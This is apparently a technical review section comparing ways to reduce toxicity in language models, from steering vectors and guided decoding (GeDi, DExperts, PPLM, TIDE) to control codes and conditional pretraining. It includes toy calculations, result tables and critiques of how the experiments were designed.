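PPLM was an early form of activation steering, and it computes a new change for every token. Most later versions add a fixed vector instead, which researchers work out once, before any text is generated. As *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* describes the approach, they usually find the vector by contrasting toxic with nontoxic behaviour, for example by using prompts that provoke toxicity. In the simplest version, they run the model on both kinds of text, average its hidden states h at one layer for each kind, and subtract:

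v = average h on nontoxic text − average h on toxic text

During generation, the program replaces h with h + s·v at that layer, where s is the steering strength. This step uses no classifier or gradients, so each token takes hardly more computation than usual. The program uses the same vector whatever the model is writing, whereas PPLM's change depends on the text so far.

The effect of a steering vector depends on the layer where it is added. Han, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* that adding a vector to the last hidden state has much the same effect as a soft blacklist of words. The model computes the logit of a token w as the product c·e_w, where c is the last hidden state and e_w is a vector belonging to the token. Adding v to c changes the logit to c·e_w + v·e_w. The extra term doesn't depend on c, so each word gets the same bonus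 or penalty in every context, as in vocabulary shifting. A vector added at an earlier layer can have more varied effects, because the later layers combine it with information about the text.

Han and colleagues' method, LM-Steer, avoids the problem at the last layer by learning a matrix W and changing the logit to c·e_w + ε·(c·We_w). The added term includes c, so it varies with the context. They trained W so that the model predicts nontoxic comments well when ε is positive and toxic comments well when ε is negative. A user can then set the direction and strength of steering by changing ε. On GPT-2 Large, LM-Steer reached a toxicity probability of 0.089, compared with 0.154 for a learned soft blacklist.

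### Reweighting by Bayes' rule

Guided decoding multiplies each candidate token's probability by the estimated probability that the resulting text is nontoxic. In the toy example, these estimates follow from the numbers already given. When the insult appears, the text is nontoxic with a probability of 0.6 × 0.05 / 0.27, or 0.11. When any other word appears, the probability is 0.6 × 0.95 / 0.73, or 0.78. The weights are therefore:

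- Insult: 0.27 × 0.11 = 0.03
- All other words: 0.73 × 0.78 = 0.57

Dividing 0.03 by the sum of the two, 0.60, gives the insult a new probability of 0.05. The insult has the same probability under a perfectly labelled "nontoxic" code, as expected when every estimate is perfect.

Squaring the classifier's estimates strengthens the steering. The insult's weight becomes 0.27 × 0.11², the weight of the other words becomes 0.73 × 0.78², and the insult's probability falls to about 0.007. This is well below its rate in nontoxic text. The output no longer matches the distribution of nontoxic text because it also omits most harmless uses of the word.

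The practical difficulty is to obtain an estimate for every candidate. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and an ordinary classifier would have to process each possible continuation separately. GeDi, the method of Krause and colleagues, avoids this with its small coded model, whose two predictions, one under each code, cover every candidate at once. Bayes' rule turns them into the estimate for each candidate:

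p(nontoxic | text) = p(nontoxic) · p(text | nontoxic) / [p(nontoxic) · p(text | nontoxic) + p(toxic) · p(text | toxic)]

In this formula, "text" includes the candidate token. The small model has already computed the probabilities of the earlier tokens, so each step needs only two new predictions instead of 50,000 classifications.

A model trained only to predict tokens tends to be a mediocre classifier. Krause and colleagues therefore added a second loss that penalises the small model for misclassifying complete training texts. They also combined the reweighting with a filter that removes many of the candidates with the lowest estimates. The filter keeps any candidate that is safe enough, which for detoxification meant an estimate above 0.97.

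### An expert and an anti-expert

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate models in place of one model with two codes. They finetuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and called it the expert. The anti-expert was another copy, which they finetuned on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. At every step, the base model and both of the others read the same text and produce logits z, z⁺ and z⁻ for the next token. DExperts adds the difference between the expert and the anti-expert to the base logits:

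new logits = z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻)

In terms of probabilities, this is

p_new(w) ∝ p(w) · [p⁺(w) / p⁻(w)]^α

A word gains probability if it is more likely under the expert than under the anti-expert, and loses probability if it is less likely. Liu and colleagues set the steering strength α to 2 after looking at the trade-off between toxicity and fluency.

The formula resembles GeDi's, but it weights each token by a ratio instead of a probability, which makes it more aggressive. Suppose the expert and the anti-expert match nontoxic and toxic text perfectly in the toy example. For the insult, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.6, or 1/12. For the other words, taken together as a single alternative, it is 0.95 / 0.4, or about 2.4. With α at 1, the insult falls to 0.013:

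| Strength | Bayes' rule with a perfect classifier | DExperts with perfect models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0005 |

Even at strength 1, DExperts goes beyond the distribution of nontoxic text. To match that distribution, the formula would have to divide by the base model's probability for the word, 0.27, instead of the anti-expert's, 0.6. Strength settings from different methods are therefore not comparable, even when the formulas look alike.

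A ratio can also become very large when the anti-expert gives a word almost no probability, which might push an absurd word to the top. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues first limit the candidates to the base model's most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.9. The expert and the anti-expert can only reorder this shortlist. The method also doesn't require access to the base model's internals. Liu and colleagues steered a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface, which returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

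### Why the contrast removes the guide's subject matter

The small models in GeDi and DExperts were trained on narrow collections of text. A model finetuned on online comments favors wording typical of online comments, so using its predictions directly would work poorly for a novel or a news report. Comparing two opposite predictions removes most of this bias.

To see why, suppose a guide's probability for a word w is a product of two factors. One, s(w), reflects the subject and style of the training collection and is the same for both classes. The other, q, reflects whether the text is toxic. The ratio between the two predictions is then

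[s(w) · q(w | nontoxic)] / [s(w) · q(w | toxic)] = q(w | nontoxic) / q(w | toxic)

and the subject factor cancels. If "moderator" is forty times as common in comments as in the base model's text, but equally common in polite and abusive comments, its ratio is 1. The guide then neither favours nor penalises it, and the base model decides whether the word fits.

Krause and colleagues tested this with film reviews. They finetuned a small model with codes for positive and negative reviews and gave it the openings of book chapters to continue. When the small model wrote the text under the "positive" code, raters thought 61% of the results resembled film reviews, compared with 2% when it guided GPT-2 XL and 3% when GPT-2 XL wrote alone. The guided text was also slightly more positive than the small model's own, at 3.65 against 3.36 on a five-point scale.

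CTRL learned its sentiment codes from Amazon reviews, and it had the same trouble as the small model did when writing text directly. With its five-star code, 29% of its continuations resembled Amazon reviews, compared with 8% for GPT-2 XL. This weakness comes from learning codes from a single kind of text and needn't affect conditional training in general. Korbak and colleagues' "good" and "bad" tokens, for example, were not tied to one kind of document.

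The cancellation fails for words associated with both the subject and the attribute. If angry reviewers discuss the plot more than satisfied ones do, the guide associates "plot" with negativity, so steering towards negative text also makes the model more likely to mention plots. Krause and colleagues trained a version of GeDi's guide without the classification loss. When they used it to steer GPT-2 XL towards negative text, 16% of the results resembled film reviews, possibly for a similar reason.

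DExperts provides further evidence that the two guides need to share a subject. Liu and colleagues tried a version in which the base model replaced the expert. The difference between the base model and the anti-expert then includes everything typical of online comments as well as what is typical of toxic ones. This version was less fluent and more toxic than the full method, with a toxicity probability of 0.19 instead of 0.13. When the expert generated text on its own, its toxicity probability was 0.46, not much better than the 0.52 of plain GPT-2 Large. Most of the benefit therefore came from contrasting the expert with the anti-expert, which can use differences between toxic and nontoxic text that finetuning on clean comments alone leaves largely unused.

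### Where the match with a control code breaks down

Reweighting can still match control codes when both learn from the same wrong labels. Suppose, as before, that one toxic text in ten is labelled "nontoxic", and that the classifier learns these labels perfectly. It then gives the insult a 0.20 probability of being in text labelled "nontoxic", and the other words 0.80. After reweighting, the insult has a probability of 0.084, the same as under a control code learned from those labels. The two methods give different results when the classifier makes additional mistakes of its own.

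Such mistakes can make reweighting useless. As one of their comparisons, Dathathri and colleagues applied Bayes' rule directly, multiplying GPT-2's probability for each candidate token by their sentiment classifier's estimate. A separate sentiment classifier found the intended sentiment in 52.2% of the results, the same share as for unmodified GPT-2. This is probably because their classifier averages the hidden states over the whole text. After twenty tokens, one more token accounts for only about a twentieth of the average, so the estimates for all the candidates are nearly equal and reweighting barely changes GPT-2's probabilities.

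Unfinished text is another source of error because practical methods only approximate the average over all possible continuations. Liu and colleagues describe FUDGE as training its classifier on partial texts to predict whether the complete text will have the attribute. GeDi applies Bayes' rule to the partial text as it stands, and Krause and colleagues noticed that this sometimes made their detoxified model stop in the middle of a sentence. They suspected that the guide model could not assign a high probability of being nontoxic to a text until it ended, which favored ending early. They corrected this by adding a prior assumption that the text is nontoxic, at odds of roughly seven to one.

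A model with control codes doesn't need a separate estimate of this kind. In training, the code described the entire segment, including the part the model had yet to predict, so the probabilities under the "nontoxic" code already reflect how nontoxic segments tend to continue. This is an advantage of learning p(x | a) directly, although learning it well requires enough labelled text.

Steering strengths above 1 also break the match, at least when the classifier is accurate. When the classifier is underconfident, a higher strength can instead bring the result closer to the correct one. GeDi illustrates both effects. Krause and colleagues divided the log-probability of a text by its length, which they found made generation more reliable for texts of different lengths. This division also dilutes the evidence from any single token, and they raised the classifier's estimates to the power of 30.

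The toy example shows how these two choices interact. Suppose the earlier tokens give no evidence either way, and we ignore GeDi's filter and the scale factor it learns in training. An exponent of 1 would lower the insult's probability as the twentieth token only from 0.27 to 0.25, while an exponent of 30 would lower it to 0.03, close to the correct 0.05. But an exponent of 30 would also make the insult practically impossible as the second token and give it a probability of 0.18 as the hundredth. A single strength setting can therefore be too strong at the start of a text and too weak later. The learned scale factor would change these numbers, but the dilution would still grow with the length of the text.

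Some methods have no setting at which they would match a control code. Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, contrast a model with a toxic version of itself. To make the toxic version, they leave the model's weights unchanged and learn 100 artificial tokens that make it write toxic comments when they precede the prompt. Their method, DetoxiGen, then subtracts probabilities instead of dividing them:

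p_new = p + α · (p − p_toxic)

The program sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest. In the toy example, with α at 1, the insult gets 0.27 + (0.27 − 0.6) = −0.06, so it is removed. With α at 5, the value that Niu and colleagues chose, the method removes any word that is more than 1.2 times as likely under the toxic version as under the base model. Removing words outright also limits what further steering can achieve. On Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, raising α from 1 to 5 lowered the toxicity probability from 0.16 to 0.10, but raising it to 9 barely helped further.

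### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to remove the dependence on a particular base model. GeDi needs a guide that divides text into the same tokens as the base model, and a steering vector fits only the model it came from. *From Chaos to Cure*, a 2026 conference paper by Shang, Cheng and colleagues, describes a method that works on finished text instead. The base model writes a response, and a smaller model, the Detoxifier, reads the prompt and response and writes a corrected version. Because the Detoxifier needs only text from the base model, it can work with different base models after being trained once.

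To create the Detoxifier's training data, the researchers searched prompts for toxic phrases of one to three tokens, had a chat model such as ChatGPT replace them with milder words of similar meaning, and let the base model continue from the cleaned prompt. In their example, "silly little fool" replaced a vulgar term the speaker had used for themselves. The Detoxifier first trained on pairs of identical responses, so that it would learn to leave good text unchanged. It then learned to turn the response to the original prompt into the response to the cleaned one.

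Shang and colleagues reduced the toxicity probability of GPT-2 XL from 0.58 to 0.07 with this method and obtained similar results with Llama 2, OPT and Mistral. For GPT-2 XL, the next best of the ten other methods they tested was DeStein, at 0.13. The procedure is closer to editing than to sampling from the base model's nontoxic texts, so the content of the corrected text depends partly on the Detoxifier and on the chat model that cleaned the prompts.

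*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, published in February 2026, goes back to PPLM's idea of following a gradient, but without access to the classifier's internal workings. Its method, TIDE, changes the prompt's embeddings, X. Let Φ(X) be the toxicity score of the text that the model writes in response. TIDE adds small random changes U₁ to U_N to the embeddings, generates a text for each, and estimates the gradient from the scores:

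g = (1/N) · Σ [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)] / μ · Uᵢ

The number μ sets the size of the random changes. If a change makes the response less toxic, its term in the sum is negative. TIDE then takes a step of fixed length in the direction opposite to g, which moves the embeddings towards the changes that reduced toxicity. It keeps the embeddings close to the originals and stops as soon as the toxicity score falls below 0.5, which took about three rounds on average for GPT-2 Large. When the researchers converted the final embeddings back into tokens, they always recovered the original prompt, so the model had received the same words with slightly different embeddings.

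*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* reports that, on 1,199 especially provocative prompts, TIDE reduced the share of prompts for which GPT-2 Large gave at least one toxic response out of three, from 64% to 0.3%. Part of this reduction follows from the design, which used Perspective both to guide the search and to grade the responses. In a supplementary test scored with Detoxify instead, TIDE still produced less toxic text than competing methods at a similar level of fluency.

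TIDE also partly resembles choosing the least toxic of many samples. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each round generated and scored 17 responses. The main comparison covers six other methods but omits choosing the best response from an equally large batch. The main tests used a low temperature, at which the model picks its most likely token almost every time, so such a batch would consist largely of near-copies. Choosing the best response would be a stronger alternative at ordinary temperatures.

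The low temperature also weakened guided decoding. SASA, a recent method that adjusts next-token probabilities, left the share of prompts with a toxic response at about 62%. Nearly all the probability was already on one token, and SASA's adjustments were too small to move much of it elsewhere. A steering strength that works well at one temperature may therefore have almost no effect at another.

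## Codes and decoding-time methods tested on the same model

Control codes and decoding-time methods would match only if every estimate were perfect, so it takes experiments to show which works better in practice. In the most direct experiment, from 2020, Gehman and colleagues applied both kinds of method to GPT-2 and tested them on RealToxicityPrompts. For control codes, they used ATCON, a version of GPT-2 to which they had added "toxic" and "nontoxic" codes after pretraining, and put the "nontoxic" code before every prompt. For comparison, they also trained GPT-2 further on nontoxic documents alone, without codes.

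The table gives the toxicity probability for each method:

| Method | Toxic prompts | Nontoxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Codes (ATCON) | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Word filter | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Further training on nontoxic text | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

At face value, this is a bad result for codes. With a prompt, they did slightly worse than a list of banned words, while PPLM cut the toxicity probability by almost half or more. The pattern was similar for expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts, which fell from 0.75 to 0.73 with codes and to 0.52 with PPLM. However, no method was safe, as every model that Gehman and colleagues tested produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 for each of 327 prompts.

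### What the codes had to learn from

ATCON's codes came late and covered only about 150,000 documents, but this doesn't readily explain its weak results. The further training without codes also came late and used about as many documents, and it reduced toxicity far more. When Gehman and colleagues repeated that training on an equally large set of toxic documents, the toxicity probability on nontoxic prompts rose from 0.48 to 0.77. So 150,000 documents are enough to change GPT-2's toxicity substantially in either direction.

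The choice of documents probably mattered more. For the training without codes, the researchers used the cleanest 2% of a web corpus, all of which scored 0.032 or lower on Perspective. ATCON got a random sample of the same corpus, where only 2.1% of documents score 0.5 or more. If the researchers labelled the sample with that cutoff, which they use elsewhere, the "toxic" code appeared on only about 3,000 documents and the "nontoxic" code on the other 147,000. The "nontoxic" code would then have indicated little more than ordinary web text, which GPT-2 already generates without a code.

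With a split of 2.1% to 97.9%, a label carries at most 0.15 bits of information, compared with one bit for an even split. ATCON had only one label per document. The code therefore provides little information about the next 20 tokens, which are all the test measures.

A fairer trial would have put codes on an even mix of clean and toxic documents. Gehman and colleagues had such a mix and used it to learn the word associations for vocabulary shifting. Their experiment mainly shows that adding rare "toxic" labels late in training does little to reduce toxic text.

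### Ten draws against twenty-five

Because PPLM is slow, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it, from 10,000 prompts, compared with 25 per prompt for every other method. Drawing fewer continuations lowers both metrics even if the text is no less toxic. The appendix lists the smaller number but describes no correction for it.

It is possible to work out how much this could matter. Suppose that each continuation is independent and that every prompt has the same chance q of a toxic one. PPLM's score on toxic prompts then gives

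1 − (1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.49

and q is about 6.5%. With 25 draws, the toxicity probability would be 1 − (1 − q)²⁵, or 0.81. Real prompts differ, which makes the increase smaller. Some almost always lead to toxic text and already count as failures after ten draws, and others almost never do. The figure of 0.81 is therefore an upper limit, and PPLM's score with 25 draws would lie somewhere between 0.49 and 0.81. On nontoxic prompts the same calculation gives a range of 0.17 to 0.37.

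PPLM still scores better than ATCON at the upper limits, but only slightly on toxic prompts (0.81 against 0.84), where it would be no better than the word filter. Its lead over further training on nontoxic text, which scored 0.59 and 0.23, could come entirely from the smaller number of draws.

The set-ups also differed in model size and sampling rule. PPLM ran on a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, and the other methods on one with 124 million. The size difference hardly matters for prompted text, since the two unmodified models scored almost the same (0.85 and 0.87 on toxic prompts, 0.47 for both on nontoxic ones). The sampling rule is a greater concern. PPLM sampled each token from the ten most likely candidates, while the other methods sampled from however many were needed to reach a total probability of 0.9, which is often far more than ten. The narrower choice excludes rare words, presumably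 including some slurs, and might lower toxicity without any steering. The comparison has no run of an unsteered GPT-2 with ten draws and ten candidates, which would have shown whether it did.

### PPLM on other models

Two later experiments tried PPLM on other models, and both found smaller effects. Welbl and colleagues applied it to their 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4. On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell only from 0.72 to 0.66, and the toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.76. Liu and colleagues used it as a baseline for DExperts on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and it did practically nothing. All three groups reported the toxicity probability on nontoxic prompts:

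| Experiment | Draws per prompt with PPLM | Without PPLM | With PPLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues, GPT-2 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Welbl and colleagues, C4 model | 25 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Large | 25 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

PPLM may suit some models better than others, but the weaker results in two of the experiments could also reflect their use of 25 draws and the wider sampling rule. If 25 draws had raised the first result to near its upper limit of 0.37, PPLM would have looked less effective in that experiment than on the C4 model.

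The number of draws can't fully explain the disagreement, because the last two experiments used the same number and still got different results. The settings also differed. Welbl and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping the predictions close to the original model's. Liu and colleagues tried several settings on just twenty prompts, looking for a good balance between toxicity and fluency. Their step size was ten times that of Gehman and colleagues, so a smaller step doesn't explain the failure on GPT-2 Large. PPLM will probably need to be tuned again for each new model, and it may not achieve the published reduction.

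On the C4 model, choosing among finished samples worked much better than PPLM. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations per prompt, stopping when a separate classifier gave one a toxicity score below 0.01. If none passed, they kept the one with the lowest score. This reduced the toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.31 on toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.05 on nontoxic ones. Adding PPLM lowered these figures to 0.23 and 0.03, so most of the combined reduction came from selection, which doesn't need access to the model's hidden states.

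### CTRL with and without a prompt

CTRL was trained with control codes from the start, so the late addition of codes can't explain its results, as it might for ATCON. CTRL has no code for toxicity, but it has one for Wikipedia, which contains fairly little toxic text. Gehman and colleagues tested CTRL with that code and with "Links", its code for general web text.

When the models wrote without a prompt, CTRL with the Wikipedia code had a much lower expected maximum toxicity than CTRL with the web code, and a lower one than GPT-2 and GPT-3. Among the toxic samples the researchers printed, the worst from CTRL with the Wikipedia code scored 0.80, while GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL with the web code all produced samples scoring 0.96 or more.

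With a prompt, most of the advantage disappeared:

| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, nontoxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| CTRL, web code | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Gehman and colleagues found this surprising because the Wikipedia version "was trained on just Wikipedia". That description is misleading, since the model is the same CTRL with a different code in front and was also trained on web pages, forum posts and product reviews. This makes the result less surprising. In training, the Wikipedia code always came before Wikipedia text, but in the test it came before half a sentence from the web, which was already toxic in more than a fifth of cases. Nothing in training taught the model to follow the code over the text when the two conflict, and half a sentence is strong evidence about what comes next. CTRL's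 training data also included the corpus the prompts came from, so the model may have been trained on some of these sentences under its web code.

ATCON shows a milder version of the same pattern. Its code reduced the toxicity probability by about a fifth without a prompt, but by only 5% on toxic prompts. The prompted figures matter more for protection against rude input, and the code was weak on toxic prompts in both models.

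### Human judgments of topic and sentiment

The remaining comparisons between CTRL and decoding-time methods concern topic and sentiment. They are only indirect evidence about toxicity, but they include human judgments.

In their tests of PPLM, Dathathri and colleagues showed raters pairs of texts, one from PPLM and one from CTRL. The raters found 56% of PPLM's texts on topic, against 50% of CTRL's. CTRL scored higher on sentiment, at 76.7% against 70%. These samples are too small to show which method is better. The topic comparison used 100 texts from CTRL and the sentiment comparison used 30, so the gap in sentiment amounts to two texts.

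The comparison was also uneven because PPLM's texts were the best of several samples, while CTRL generated only one per prompt. CTRL's usual sampling method nearly always picks the most likely token, so repeated samples would have varied little. Without selection, PPLM's success rate for sentiment was only about 40% in a separate round of ratings. CTRL's codes also did not all match the topics. Two of PPLM's seven topics, the military and space, had no corresponding code, and the researchers left them out. On the other five, CTRL's success rate ranged from 25% for legal topics (the code stands for r/legaladvice) to 100% for religion (the code was "Christianity"). PPLM's ranged from 41% to 69% on the same topics in the separate round. A code works well when it stands for exactly what the user wants, while PPLM's word lists can define any topic moderately well.

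An automatic classifier judged CTRL's sentiment correct 97% of the time, much more often than the raters did, compared with 79% for PPLM. The classifier was trained on film reviews, and CTRL's sentiment code prompts the model to write a product review, so CTRL's output probably resembled the training data more closely than PPLM's did.

That code works poorly when the text shouldn't be a review, as in a test by Krause and colleagues that used the openings of 50 book chapters. Raters scored how positive each continuation was from 1 to 5, and unsteered GPT-2 XL scored 3.18.

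| Method | Positive requested | Negative requested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi guiding GPT-2 XL | 3.65 | 1.98 | 1.67 |
| GeDi's guide model writing alone | 3.36 | 2.15 | 1.21 |
| PPLM on GPT-2 XL | 3.53 | 2.62 | 0.91 |
| CTRL | 2.86 | 2.90 | −0.04 |

CTRL's codes had no effect on the tone of these texts, but codes can work outside the kind of text they come from. The model that guides GeDi also has codes, and its codes changed the tone a good deal even when it generated text on its own, although most of its texts turned into film reviews.

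The first two rows come close to a controlled experiment, because they use the same coded model trained on the same labels and differ only in how it was used. The model controlled tone better when it guided another model than when it generated text alone. The gap was wider for a version trained without the extra classification loss, where the difference between positive and negative was 0.63 when it generated text alone and 2.00 when it guided GPT-2 XL. Part of this gap must come from steering strength, because GeDi amplified the effect of the codes, which acted at their ordinary strength when the model generated text alone. The experiment did not include strengthened codes like the ones Fan's group used for topics.

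Liu and colleagues repeated the sentiment comparison with 5,000 neutral web prompts, to which GPT-2 Large gives positive and negative continuations equally often. When the goal was positive text, a classifier judged 62% of CTRL's continuations positive, compared with 53% for PPLM, 86% for GeDi and 94% for DExperts. They also used 2,500 prompts for which GPT-2 Large had written only negative continuations. On these, the figures were 19% for CTRL, 9% for PPLM, 27% for GeDi and 36% for DExperts. The harder prompts favor CTRL somewhat, because the researchers chose them based on GPT-2's responses, and a different model would probably write some positive continuations without any code.

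CTRL did slightly better than PPLM in this experiment but much worse on the book chapters, so it is unclear which of the two is better. GeDi beat CTRL in both experiments, and DExperts beat CTRL in the one that included them both.

### GeDi and DExperts on toxicity

Krause and colleagues used human raters to measure toxicity. They took prompts from the beginnings of toxic online comments, keeping those that a classifier could not label confidently, so that the prompts would elicit aggressive text without being plainly abusive. Raters scored 100 texts per model from 1 (nontoxic) to 3 (toxic). GPT-2 XL averaged 1.45 alone and 1.17 with GeDi, a reduction of a little over 60% when measured from the scale's minimum of 1.

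Liu and colleagues compared GeDi with their own method, DExperts, on GPT-2 Large and 10,000 nontoxic prompts, with PPLM on 1,000 of them:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unchanged | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| PPLM | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Further training on nontoxic text | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GeDi | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| DExperts | 0.31 | 0.13 |

DExperts reduced the toxicity probability of Ada, a small GPT-3 model accessed through OpenAI's API, from 0.515 to 0.111, even though the expert and anti-expert were both versions of GPT-2.

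The toxicity comparison includes no model that writes under a control code, so ATCON can be compared with the decoding-time methods only indirectly, through further training on nontoxic text. That training did better than ATCON on the smaller GPT-2 and worse than GeDi and DExperts on GPT-2 Large. Guided decoding would therefore very likely beat ATCON in a direct test, but these results don't show how it would fare against codes with more and better labels.

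Human raters found a smaller difference in toxicity than Perspective's scores showed. Liu and colleagues showed them 240 pairs of continuations, one from DExperts and one from plain GPT-2. The raters judged the DExperts continuation less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic. This is consistent with the large fall in toxicity probability, because the raters saw randomly chosen continuations of harmless prompts, whereas toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25. Most randomly chosen continuations of such prompts are harmless with or without steering, so there is usually little difference to notice. The raters' figure is closer to what someone reading a single response would notice, while toxicity probability is more relevant to a company serving millions of responses.

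### A replication from 2026

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, retested DExperts on the smallest GPT-2, using the expert and anti-expert published by Liu's group. They lowered the steering strength from 2 to 1.5 to make the text more natural. They generated one continuation for each prompt in a subset of RealToxicityPrompts. The share of continuations scoring 0.5 or more on Perspective fell from 4.2% for plain GPT-2 to zero with DExperts.

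This supports the original finding, but the zero is best read as a large reduction in toxic text rather than its complete elimination. The toxicity probability of 0.13 that Liu and colleagues measured over 25 draws implies that, on average, at least one continuation in about 180 was toxic. A rate that low can easily yield no toxic text in a modest sample. Surana and colleagues also added a penalty for repeated words when they ran DExperts, but their settings for plain GPT-2 don't include one. Perspective has also changed since 2021.

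The second test by Surana and colleagues covered implicit hate, meaning hostile claims about a group in polite language and without slurs. It used prompts from ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. With DExperts, 1.5% of the continuations scored as toxic. Surana and colleagues take the rise from zero to 1.5% as a sign that the method is brittle. The failures they describe include stereotypes presented as facts and compliments that contain an insult. They suspect that the anti-expert is the cause, since it was trained mostly on openly abusive comments and on few examples of polite hostility.

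That explanation is plausible, because DExperts can only penalise wording to which the anti-expert assigns a higher probability than the expert does. But the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers report no figure for plain GPT-2 on the ToxiGen prompts. DExperts removed most of the toxic text if the unsteered model's rate would have been 10%, but had no effect if it would have been 1.5%. They also let the model write up to 30 tokens instead of 20, which gives it more room for a toxic remark. Surana and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective has trouble recognising implicit hate, so it probably undercounts hateful continuations, and their true share may be well above 1.5%. They propose training the anti-expert on ToxiGen itself, which would test their explanation directly.

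## Codes from the start of pretraining versus correction afterwards

The comparisons on GPT-2 omit the strongest case for control codes, a model that learns a toxicity code during pretraining. ATCON learned its codes after pretraining, and CTRL's codes named the sources of text. Korbak and colleagues trained a model with toxicity codes from the start of pretraining and compared it with models that received the same labels later or used them differently. Their models had only 124 million parameters, but later projects have tried related labels on models more than ten times as large.

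### Five uses for a toxicity score

Korbak and colleagues built Detoxify's scores into five training objectives and compared each with standard next-token training. They used the same model design and number of training tokens in every case.

- Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence.
- Filtering discards every document whose average toxicity is above a cutoff. The model reads the remaining documents several times to use up the token budget.
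- Unlikelihood training treats clean sentences as usual. For each token in a sentence above the cutoff, it maximises log(1 − p) instead of log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's contribution to training by exp(R/β), where R is minus the toxicity score and β controls how much the score matters.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same, but first subtracts from R the reward that the model predicted at that token.

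For toxicity, the researchers set β to 1, which gives a harmless sentence a weight of about 1 and a certainly toxic one a weight of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The model therefore still learns from toxic text. In the toy example, where the context makes toxic text 40% likely, this weighting would lower the insult's probability only from 0.27 to about 0.16. Advantage-weighted regression has the same limit, because subtracting a prediction doesn't change the ratio between the weights of two sentences in the same context.

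Unlikelihood training is much harsher. If the model gives an insult a probability of 0.6, the penalty is −log(1 − 0.6), or about 0.92, and it disappears only when the probability reaches zero. The penalty also applies to every harmless word in a flagged sentence, including "the" and "is".

### Less toxicity at little cost in ability

To measure toxicity, Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 unprompted samples of up to 128 tokens from each model and averaged their Detoxify scores. The standard model averaged 0.0141 and the model with codes 0.0011. If every sample scored either 1 (toxic) or 0 (harmless), these averages would mean about 58 toxic texts from the standard model and 4 or 5 from the model with codes. The reduction was similar for the highest score expected among 25 samples, so the codes also helped with the worst cases.

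Filtering gave the next best trade-off. Unlikelihood training also reduced toxicity substantially, but the two regression methods reduced it only slightly, as one might expect from their weights.

Only about the safest 5% of sentences generally received the "good" code, as Korbak and colleagues explained on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. At that split, each sentence's label carries up to 0.29 bits of information, whereas ATCON's labels carried at most 0.15 bits for a whole document. The model learned English from the whole corpus, but when given the "good" code, it in effect wrote like the safest 5%.

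This probably explains why the codes cost so little in ability. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the model with codes was slightly more accurate than the standard one. The other objectives lowered accuracy, and unlikelihood training did so severely. Korbak and colleagues also finetuned each model on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark:

| Pretraining objective | Average GLUE score |
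|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 |
| Filtering | 71.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 |
| No pretraining | 53.4 |

The gap of 0.7 points between standard and conditional training is about as large as the variation between repeated finetuning runs. The two regression methods may have done poorly because of their batch size rather than their objectives. In the toxicity experiment, they used batches 16 times as large as the other methods did, so their models had a sixteenth as many weight updates for the same amount of text. In a parallel experiment on avoiding personal information, where every method used the smaller batches, the same two objectives scored 70.1 and 72.7.

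The codes made the text somewhat less varied. Across 2,048 samples, the model with codes used a narrower range of words than the standard model. But its individual samples were about as free of repetition as the standard model's, so it hadn't fallen into loops. Some narrowing is expected when a code applies to 5% of the sentences in the corpus.

Detoxify supplied both the labels and the final scores, which biases the results in favor of every method that used it. The model with codes may have learned to avoid Detoxify's false alarms as well as real abuse, and any abuse that Detoxify misses would have counted as clean in both training and testing. The experiment also included no decoding-time method. DExperts, or choosing the cleanest of several samples, might have reduced the standard model's toxicity just as much. The GPT-2 results can't provide this comparison, because an average score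 for unprompted text isn't comparable with a toxicity probability over 25 continuations.

### Prompts written to provoke abuse

Korbak and colleagues also had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows instructions, write prompts likely to draw offensive replies. In each of ten rounds, they gave it examples from a growing pool of prompts, favoring those that had worked best. The model with codes gave less toxic replies after ten rounds than the standard model did after one.

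The model with codes was still vulnerable, and its toxicity kept rising from round to round with no clear sign of levelling off. Replies to the most effective prompt had an average toxicity of 0.96 for the standard model and 0.16 for the model with codes.

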